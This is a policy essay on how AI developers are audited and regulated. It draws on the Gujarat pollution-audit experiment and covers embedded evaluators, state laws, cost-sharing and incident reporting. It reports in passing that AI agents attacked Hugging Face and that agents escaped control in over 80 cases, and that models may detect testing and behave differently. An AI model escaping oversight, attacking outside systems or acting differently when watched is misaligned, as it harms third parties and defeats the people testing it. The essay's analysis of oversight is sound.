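The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because the plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat checks together. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped. But Duflo and colleagues did not randomise the bonus, so something else could have caused the rise. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor can keep the higher fee and invent the readings, and even with checks, a reputation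 for leniency remains valuable if plants can still choose their auditors.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment does not show whether plants would willingly pay into one.

### Four designs for AI

| Design | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Main weakness | Closest example |
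|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | A lenient tester gets more work | Illinois's compulsory audits; California's voluntary ones |
| Testers assigned from a common fund | An authority or a random draw | All developers, through the fund | There may be too few testers to assign | None in AI; Gujarat comes closest |
| Government testers | The government | Taxpayers | The government may lack expertise or a right of access | UK AI Security Institute |
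| Evaluators embedded in the company | So far, the developer | The developer or the evaluator's own donors | The developer can limit what they see | METR at Anthropic |

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Embedding affects what the evaluator can see but leaves open who pays, which could be the developer, a common fund or a government. The arrangement closest to the Gujarat experiment would have an authority assign the embedded evaluator and a common fund pay for the work, but no developer has agreed to this.

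Government testers don't need to please a developer to get paid. Gujarat turned to private auditors after its own inspectors proved disappointing, but its regulator had about 20,000 plants to oversee. An agency responsible for a handful of frontier developers could examine each one much more closely, if it could hire people who understand the models.

### The case for and against private verifiers

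Several American proposals rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers. The government sets the safety outcomes, and the organisations compete to certify that developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this a regulatory market. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, proposed a version that he compares to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

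They argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that rules fixed in advance can't keep up. In their view, private specialists are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their tests.

The main objection to these proposals is that most would let the developer choose and pay the organisation that certifies it. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers article carried by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, argues that competition makes companies better at giving customers what they want, and a developer may want a quick and painless certificate. Gujarat's auditors also competed for customers, and they produced cheap audits with invented readings.

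The essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers lose their own money if they underestimate the risk. Suppose an insurer covers up to $2 billion of harm and the true chance of a full claim is 2% a year. Its expected claims are $40 million a year. If the insurer believes a developer's reassurances and charges only $10 million, it loses an average of $30 million a year, whereas a verification organisation that makes the same mistake keeps its fee.

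But the insurer might take a long time to discover its mistake. At 2% a year, there is an 82% chance that no claim arrives in the first ten years. If none does, the lax insurer will look more profitable than a careful rival that charged more and lost the customer. Insurance also covers only harm for which a court would hold the developer liable, and the insurer pays no more than the policy's limit, however bad the disaster. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms better than the catastrophes that the state AI laws mainly address.

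### What Illinois, California and Connecticut have enacted

When compulsory audits begin in Illinois, developers will hire and pay their own auditors, as in the design that failed in Gujarat. The auditors will mainly check whether a developer followed its own framework. This narrow scope limits the damage a lenient auditor can do, but also what a strict one can find.

California regulates who may audit AI developers, but developers can still decline an outside audit. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the Assembly bill, said that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

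From 1 January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law will have to register with the state. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, these auditors may not have financial or business interests that would be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer within the past 12 months. The article describes no system for assigning auditors or paying them from a common fund.

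Senate Bill 813 adds a voluntary credential for verification organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version set a higher standard, defining these organisations by their ability to assess whether AI systems "substantially exceed" the minimum legal requirements.

LawAI's essay describes Senate Bill 813 as a failed bill that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. The law that Newsom signed offers a weaker reward for being audited. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The weaker reward may lead to better audits. A certificate that guaranteed protection would be just as valuable to a developer whether the auditor was lenient or strict, but if the plaintiff can challenge the audit in court, the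 developer has some reason to choose an auditor that a judge would respect.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered the state to move faster. According to CalMatters, the bill had given the responsible agency until January 2028 to begin choosing and regulating verification organisations. The order requires the agency to publish the criteria by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two deadlines for the register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also asks for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether to place verification organisations inside frontier developers, and whether these organisations should check the developers' frameworks and risk assessments.

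A pilot scheme in Connecticut lets a state department approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a developer in court but would not fully protect it.

### Evaluators inside the company

The pledges of September 2026 went further on access than any of these laws. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The White House accord later that month provided only for an external auditor or evaluator.

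Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. The company also named the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should be experts, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

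A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not fit this condition well. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, while a small non-profit might not be, but it would still have a partnership to protect. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

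Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six embedded researchers would struggle to read everything a frontier developer produces. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he calls six people a pilot. This is a good reason not to treat a clean report as proof of safety, but six people with full access could still find problems that a larger team without access would miss.

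OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research, METR and the research company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms don't give them the employee-level access that Altman had promised. He thinks the terms may still satisfy the White House accord.

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and one of the dismissed employees said former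 colleagues were afraid to speak.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them and publish the results. Narrow investigations would then be easier to spot because readers could see which claims nobody had checked.

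An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum essay, argues that evaluation organisations sometimes have an incentive to side with AI companies against regulation. It also objects that their work assumes someone will stop a dangerous model, although no regulation requires anyone to act on alarming results. Apollo's call for stronger outside testing suggests that evaluators do not always side with the companies. But an evaluator has reason to hesitate before publishing a harsh report if the developer can exclude it the next year.

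### How to pay a private regulator

A government could try to fix these incentives by paying verifiers itself. *Both Eyes Open*, a preprint by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), models a regulatory market in which private regulators oversee AI companies racing to build a new technology. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. The companies see its choice and then decide whether to be careful or cut corners and move faster. If a regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows that company down.

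Bova and colleagues find that it doesn't work to pay regulators a bounty for each violation they catch. Suppose good tests cost a regulator $1 million per company and the bounty is $3 million. Once companies see the good tests, they behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses $1 million per company. It would do better not to invest in good tests, but then the companies would go back to cutting corners.

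Bova and colleagues recommend a "vigilant incentive", which pays regulators every time unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With the same $3 million payment, a regulator that has good tests deters violations and keeps $2 million after costs. A regulator with no tests attracts unsafe behaviour and loses its payment whenever the government finds that it missed this behaviour. But if the government found only a quarter of these failures, the regulator would earn more by not testing, an average of $2.25 million. In this example, the scheme works only if the government finds more than a third of the failures.

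The government therefore needs to be a capable tester itself, which weakens the argument that private regulators can make up for its lack of expertise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government would have to monitor the AI market closely. They still find that a regulatory market balances the risk of disaster against the harm of needless delay better than direct government regulation does. However, if the dangers turn out to be small, generous payments lead to overregulation.

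Some of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. It has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that learn from one another's success, whereas frontier AI has a handful of each. Bad regulators in the model miss violations because they haven't invested in good tests, not because they want to please a customer. Every AI company in the model must also use a private regulator that can slow it down, a power Illinois does not give its auditors.

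### Would the Gujarat reform work for AI?

Random assignment would stop AI developers from choosing a lenient tester, but the rest of the Gujarat system depended on a standard way to measure pollution. Auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, so a large difference between their readings was good evidence of a bad audit.

Tests for dangerous AI capabilities often have no such standard. One team may fail to get a model to help with a cyberattack, while another succeeds because it has better tools or more patience. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Honest teams can therefore disagree, and if a fund paid testers for agreeing with a second team, they might run the same conventional tests and miss the same dangers.

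Repeat checks would work better for plain facts. An assigned tester could check whether the developer supplied the same model its staff use, ran the tests it promised, and monitored every internal use. A second team checking the same records should get the same answers. Gujarat's plants knew in advance when auditors would visit, so they could have cut emissions for the day. AI developers could prepare for a test in a similar way, so unannounced checks on models already in use would be valuable.

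Gujarat also had far more testers than AI does. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the sample. The colleges that repeated the firms' measurements never competed with them for audits. CNBC describes the independent AI evaluators as a handful of small groups, and one of them, METR, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If an authority drew at random from three qualified evaluators, a developer with a favourite would still get that evaluator a third of the time. The evaluators would also have to check one another's work.

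The same small group of experts moves between developers, governments and outside organisations. Ziosi discloses that people who contributed to the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports. California's 12-month rule for auditors would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a stricter rule could leave too few people to do the work.

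One possible advantage of having few testers is that they may have more reason to protect their reputations. Duflo and colleagues suggest this is true of auditors in a concentrated market, but they add that American experience shows this incentive is not enough without oversight. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. An AI evaluator might need months to understand how a developer trains and monitors its models, so an authority could assign one for several years and then replace it.

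Even with honest testers, AI developers would have less to fear from a bad report than Gujarat's plants did. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants at least once. The American state laws limit fines to a few million dollars, and none of them lets an auditor or a regulator halt a model's release because it failed a test.

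## Is the burden fairly shared, and does it matter if firms think not?

Companies and their critics make three different complaints about the fairness of AI safety duties:

- A duty costs some developers more than others relative to their size.
- It misses rivals whose models are just as dangerous.
- It brings trouble to developers that report candidly, while silent ones escape.

A change that answers one complaint can make another worse. For example, exempting small companies lowers their costs but leaves more potentially dangerous models outside the law.

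### What testing costs a small developer

Much of the cost of compliance is about the same whatever a company's size. If writing a framework, assessing models and filing reports cost $5 million a year, a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on compliance. Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by August 2026, would spend less than 0.01%.

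Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, accepts that large companies can comply with rules more easily, just as restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than a single restaurant does. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and Kahn thinks the public is better off with the rules than without them.

The tests themselves may cost little compared with training a model. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, Wilson (2024) estimated that a high-quality set of tests before a model's release would cost about $235,000. That is 0.12% of the estimated $191 million Google spent training Gemini and 0.3% of the estimated $78 million OpenAI spent training GPT-4. Wilson worked for an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and called her calculations "back-of-the-napkin math". Even at ten times her estimate,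 the tests would cost only 1.2% as much as training Gemini and 3% as much as training GPT-4.

Wilson's estimate doesn't include the cost of containing a dangerous model during the tests, or of releasing it late. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). A $20 million delay, the figure in the earlier reporting example, would cost 85 times as much as Wilson's tests, so a small developer might be able to afford the tests but not the delay.

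### Splitting the bill for shared tests

A testing pool could make tests cheaper for everyone, but its members would have to agree on how to divide the cost. Suppose three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, need sets of tests that cost $10 million, $25 million and $40 million. Birch's set includes all of Ash's tests, and Cedar's includes all of Birch's. Buying separately, they would spend $75 million in total, while a pool could buy Cedar's set once for $40 million and meet all three developers' needs.

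Ash has the least dangerous model but the most customers, with 50% of the three companies' revenue. Birch has 30% and Cedar 20%. The table compares three ways to divide the $40 million.

| Developer | Stand-alone cost | Equal split | Split by revenue | Shapley rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $10 million | $13.3 million | $20 million | $3.3 million |
| Birch | $25 million | $13.3 million | $12 million | $10.8 million |
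| Cedar | $40 million | $13.3 million | $8 million | $25.8 million |

If the three companies split the bill equally, Ash would pay more than it would alone, so it would rather leave. Birch and Cedar would then pay $20 million each, and the three companies together would spend $50 million instead of $40 million. Splitting the bill by revenue would give Ash an even stronger reason to leave.

The Shapley rule, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised, charges each member the amount it adds to the bill, averaged over every order in which the members could join. When tests are nested, as they are here, this means splitting the cost of each block of tests equally among the developers that need it. All three developers need the first $10 million of tests, so they pay about $3.3 million each. Only Birch and Cedar need the next $15 million, so each pays another $7.5 million. Only Cedar needs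 the last $15 million, so it pays that full amount. Each developer's total is less than it would pay for testing alone.

The Shapley rule has a weakness when members can misrepresent which tests they need. If Cedar persuaded the pool that its model needed only Birch's tests, its charge would fall by $15 million, from $25.8 million to $10.8 million. Under the revenue split, the same lie would reduce the total bill to $25 million and Cedar's share by only $3 million, from $8 million to $5 million. A pool that used the Shapley rule would therefore need someone other than its members to decide which tests each model required.

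The example also assumes that a test costs nothing to repeat once someone has designed it. In practice, each developer would have to pay to run the tests on its own model, so the pool could share only the cost of designing them.

### Why regulators charge by revenue

A regulator may prefer fees based on revenue even though they fail the stand-alone test. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, while the danger of an unreleased model is hard to measure and easy to dispute. Large companies can also better afford the fee. Because the law requires payment, Ash can't leave the pool, although it may lobby against the fee.

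Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, funds its online safety work by charging internet companies with worldwide revenue of £250 million or more, unless their UK revenue is less than £10 million. A large company with few problems may therefore pay more than a small one that takes up much of Ofcom's time.

The European Commission uses a different formula to charge very large online platforms for their supervision. The fee depends on the number of users but is capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Meta complained that profitable companies had to make up the difference, and it and TikTok sued. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled their fees because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act, but kept the fees in effect while the Commission corrected this. A profit cap would cause a similar argument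 in AI, where a developer can have billions of dollars in revenue and still make a loss.

### Who falls under the thresholds

The computing and revenue thresholds in the state laws are meant to spare small companies. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which cosponsored California's law, told Fortune (2025) that the worries about start-ups were "overblown", because a model above the computing threshold costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. *SB 53 FAQs*, a defence of an earlier draft of that law, cites a lower estimate in the high tens of millions, which a tiny start-up still could not afford.

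Critics such as Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz replied that the law could still make compliance hard for smaller companies and entrench the largest ones. According to an article in Lawfare, start-ups dispute that the revenue threshold protects them. A start-up that hopes to compete at the frontier may well plan to pass $500 million in revenue, and its investors will consider the cost of the duties that apply above that level. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", but WIRED wrote that a handful soon could.

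The thresholds also leave gaps. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a developer can make a smaller model more capable by training it on better data or on a larger model's answers. A company with a very large model but few customers escapes most of the California law's requirements, because these apply only above both thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes different thresholds for a federal law. The law would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure, if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The table applies both sets of thresholds to three invented companies whose only revenue comes from AI.

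| Company | California's law | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| New laboratory: no revenue, $2 billion research budget, model above 10^26 | Basic duties only | Covered |
| Established developer: $10 billion revenue, model at 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up: $100 million revenue, $200 million research budget, model above 10^26 | Basic duties only | Not covered |

Anthropic's version would cover the rich newcomer that California mostly exempts, which partly answers the complaint that the rules miss some rivals. It would not add to the small start-up's costs, but only because it doesn't cover that start-up's model at all. If the model were as dangerous as the others, the larger companies could still complain.

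### Open-weight and foreign rivals

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the model and run it on their own computers. They can test a model before release as well as other developers can, but afterwards they can't monitor its users or withdraw it. If a law required monitoring after release, developers of closed models could complain that their open-weight rivals escaped the duty, and open-weight developers could complain that they had no way to comply.

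Supporters of open models say the public would lose out if rules made them scarce. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open weights strengthen competition. Its signatories include Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz and smaller developers such as Mistral, Reflection and Arcee AI.

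OpenAI says it signed the letter too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) gives OpenAI's view that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier, and that safety law shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name". Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wants rules that allow open models but address their particular risks. If the duties depended on a model's capabilities, most open models would be exempt, as would weak closed ones. A dangerous open model would need stricter testing before release, because its developer couldn't correct a mistake later.

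Meta has combined its case for open models with a complaint about China. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the company released the models in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg criticised American restrictions that he said benefited foreign laboratories. President Trump had ordered a voluntary review of advanced models before release, but his administration missed its 1 August deadline to announce the details. Zuckerberg preferred "close proactive collaboration" with the government to "a rigid process and review timeline", according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*, which adds that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

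In a letter to California's governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's Lehane (2025) said that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their US competitors. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned in August 2026 that a federal agency for AI would leave models waiting in "long queues" while China adopted no such constraints.

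Kahn answers that China already has some stricter AI laws, on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. This reply is weak because labelling doesn't show whether a model can help build a weapon. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) argues that selling advanced chips to China threatens America's lead far more than one state law for the largest companies. He has a point about scale, but Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that would buy the chips.

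The complaint about foreign rivals is much stronger against some duties than others. A Chinese developer gains almost nothing when OpenAI has to fill in California's short form. It could gain months if OpenAI had to wait for permission to release a model, but none of the four laws described earlier requires that.

### The price of candour

Arnold and Llerena warn that while most reporting remains voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They don't measure the difference, but a hypothetical case shows how it could arise.

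Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year, and one discloses eight while the other discloses one. If each disclosed incident has a 5% chance of leading to an investigation that costs $20 million, the candid developer expects to lose $8 million and the secretive one $1 million. Now suppose the law requires both to report everything, with a $1 million fine for each hidden incident. Even if the state found every hidden incident and imposed the fine, this would only cancel the secretive developer's advantage, since both would expect to lose $10 million.

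California is unlikely to find every firm that fails to comply with SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The law relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

OpenAI could cite its own treatment as evidence that the burden is unfairly shared. California's lawsuit against the company uses the more than 80 cases of agents escaping control that OpenAI itself reported to the state. But the attack on Hugging Face became public without OpenAI's help, so the state might have sued even if the company had reported less.

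Compulsory disclosure can reduce this unfairness if the authority enforces it. When Anthropic endorsed California's law, it said that without it developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would create a "level playing field". The law would require more of companies that had published little. Another Lawfare article gives the example of xAI, which had drawn criticism for opaque safety testing.

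### Do large developers want rules that hurt their rivals?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or a few companies in it, gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. A company might welcome a law that costs it money if the law costs its rivals more. If a rule cost a market leader $20 million but drove out a competitor whose customers then brought the leader $100 million in profit, the leader would gain $80 million.

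Since 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being chiefly responsible for state laws that were damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported the exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. In August 2026, he said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones.

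The exemption is good evidence against the simplest version of Sacks's charge, because a rule can't directly raise the costs of a company it doesn't cover. It is weaker evidence against the charge that leading developers want to burden one another or discourage start-ups near the threshold. Amodei evidently expected this suspicion. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he said that Anthropic wanted neither to hold back competitors nor to be accused of it.

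*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the technology industry's lobbying weakened California's bill, which doesn't look like a united campaign for stricter rules. Large companies would have had less reason to weaken the bill if they had all seen it as a barrier against competitors.

In its 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This could have given OpenAI an advantage, because it had already announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while Meta had refused to sign the code. OpenAI also asked the state to exempt smaller developers, so the disadvantage would have fallen mainly on its large rivals.

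### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, a month after it admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

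Reporters disagree about how much OpenAI had changed its position. Quiroz-Gutierrez says that it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, while Engadget dates its opposition to 2024, before SB 53 existed, and may be referring to an earlier bill. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) calls it a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's 2025 letter never named SB 53. But the change was substantial, because the letter asked for a way to satisfy California's rules by signing up to someone else's, and OpenAI later asked California to add rules of its own.

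Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that large companies like OpenAI may already have the systems and money to absorb the cost of such safeguards, while competitors may not. A stronger law could then protect OpenAI's lead. The argument is most convincing for engineering work that OpenAI has already done. If a law requires monitoring that OpenAI has built and its rivals haven't, most of the new spending falls on the rivals, even if OpenAI wants the law for safety reasons.

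But the amendment would burden smaller companies only if it covered them, and OpenAI says it shouldn't. Lehane's September 2026 article calls for federal safety rules that apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", not to start-ups or small developers. The amendment would also cover the kind of failure that had just embarrassed OpenAI, so OpenAI would be one of the first companies at risk of breaking it.

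The request fits both a desire for safety and a desire for an advantage, and OpenAI may well have had both. It also wanted to look responsible after the attack. Legislators can judge the proposal without knowing OpenAI's motives by asking what the monitoring would catch, what it would cost each developer, and whether a newcomer could buy it instead of building it.

### Does unfairness change what companies do?

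A company that cared only about profit would ignore a rule's unfairness unless it cost the company money. It often would, because a developer that spends a month on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. This gives the developer a reason to test less even if nobody there feels wronged. A sense of unfairness would have a separate effect if managers did less than the law required because they felt foolish obeying it while others got away with breaking it.

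The best-known evidence on this comes from environmental law. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan surveyed 233 American firms in several industries. They asked whether each firm had heard about severe penalties against other companies and whether it had done anything in response.

Only 42% of the firms could identify the prominent case the researchers had in mind for their industry, but 89% could recall some enforcement action against another firm. Some 63% said they had taken at least one step towards better compliance after hearing about such cases. Most firms were already complying for other reasons, so Thornton and colleagues concluded that the penalties mainly reassured them that obeying the law was not foolish. News of a penalty also reminded them to check that their own procedures worked.

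The survey relied on firms' accounts of their own behaviour, and a company has little reason to tell a researcher that it breaks the law when others do. Nor does the survey show what happens when a firm sees a rival go unpunished. It does suggest that a regulator can keep the support of law-abiding companies by punishing offenders openly. The American state laws have given AI developers little reassurance that offenders will be punished, since incident reports are confidential and California sued OpenAI under other laws.

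Large companies may be less discouraged than small ones when a rival escapes enforcement. *Motivating Management* (2005), by Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, drew on interviews in the electroplating and chemical industries and found that small and medium-sized companies worried much more about enforcement than large ones did. Many of the large chemical companies went well beyond the law because they wanted to manage risks and keep the public's acceptance. Frontier developers are closer to those companies in size and public attention, so a rival's escape might do less to weaken their efforts. But public pressure may be weaker on AI developers, because outsiders can't watch their tests the way a chemical plant's neighbours can see and smell its failures.

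Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite (1996) studied a different kind of fairness in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*. They compared how fairly Australian nursing home managers felt inspectors had treated them with the homes' later compliance. Of the aspects of fair treatment they measured, only the managers' sense of control over the process was clearly linked to better compliance. A regulator might therefore improve compliance by listening to developers before it decides a case, even if it rejects their complaints. The study does not show whether the managers cared about how other homes were treated.

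No published study appears to measure whether AI developers think their duties are fair, or whether that belief changes how well they test and report. A survey like that of Thornton and colleagues would not produce reliable percentages, because there are too few frontier developers. Interviews with the employees who run tests and write reports would be more useful, as would internal messages that emerge in lawsuits. Most of the available evidence is public statements by executives and lobbyists, whose job is partly to get better rules for their companies.

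### Grievance or bargaining position?

A company may say a rule is unfair because its managers believe it, because they want a better deal, or both. Its private statements don't reliably show which. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that opponents of SB 53 mostly took their objections about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws to the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, instead of publishing them. They had no public audience to impress, but they were still trying to persuade him to change the bill.

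A company's response to a remedy reveals more than its original complaint. A developer that sincerely objects to conflicting state rules should support a single federal rule of equal strength. One that sincerely objects because rivals are exempt should accept the duty once those rivals are covered too. If the developer then raises a new objection to the same duty, it probably objected to having the duty at all.

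In 2025 OpenAI said that inconsistent state standards would help its Chinese competitors. A year later it supported several state laws and asked for one to become stricter, although Chinese companies were no more likely to obey it. OpenAI attributes some of its new support to the recent jump in its models' capabilities, which could be a sincere reason to accept a burden it once thought too heavy. But if so, the complaint about China was never decisive, and legislators should give it less weight the next time a developer makes it.

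## What makes firms report candidly?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on incidents that OpenAI reported to the state. A rival's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a shorter report is safer. A government that wants developers to explain their failures in detail, but also wants to punish them for those failures, has to decide how it will use each report.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, railways, nuclear power and healthcare. Some of the systems it covers help an industry learn from its mistakes, while others help the authorities hold someone responsible. Few do both, because a firm that expects a fine has a reason to leave out the details that others could learn from.

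Punishment can still be useful. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that compulsory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly by deterring careless security. Governments that want both learning and punishment may therefore need separate channels. In the industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, regulators usually run the compulsory systems, while agencies that can't punish anyone tend to run systems for learning. Firms may trust these agencies more, and the agencies have less reason to discourage reports than a regulator, which may worry that many reported incidents will make it look incompetent.

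A separate channel for learning from incidents protects a developer only if the agency that imposes penalties can't obtain the reports made through it. California's emergency office, for example, may share incident reports with other state agencies. But if the barrier is too strong, a developer could escape a penalty by reporting a serious incident through the protected channel. The law could prevent this by stating that a voluntary report never satisfies a compulsory reporting duty.

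More channels also mean more paperwork. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Wei and Heim note that this makes the data harder to combine and learn from. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose a common reporting standard for government, industry and non-profits, which would help.

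### Aviation's success and the railways' failure

Wei and Heim call the US Aviation Safety Reporting System the "gold standard" of voluntary reporting to an agency that doesn't regulate. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send reports of hazards and mistakes to NASA rather than their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes details that would identify the reporter. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use a report in an enforcement action, and the reporter gets some protection from liability.

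Since 1975, the system has received more than two million reports. It regularly alerts the industry to hazards, including some that other sources had missed. But the number of reports doesn't show how many accidents the system prevented. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) cites a 2004 government finding that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme to evaluate the system's overall effectiveness.

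The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of them later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted operator were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to take part. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in the design of its system, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions.

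AI may have more in common with the railways than with aviation. Developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details and have almost no unionised staff. Removing names from reports also protects a developer much less than a pilot, because a reader can often guess which of a few companies had the incident. A system closer to aviation's would take reports from individual engineers, who far outnumber the companies and often know about a problem before their company has decided whether it is reportable.

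### Wider and clearer triggers

Near misses are far more common than disasters, so a reporting system that excludes them provides little to learn from. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Researchers broadly agree that authorities shouldn't punish people for reporting their own near misses, since nobody was hurt.

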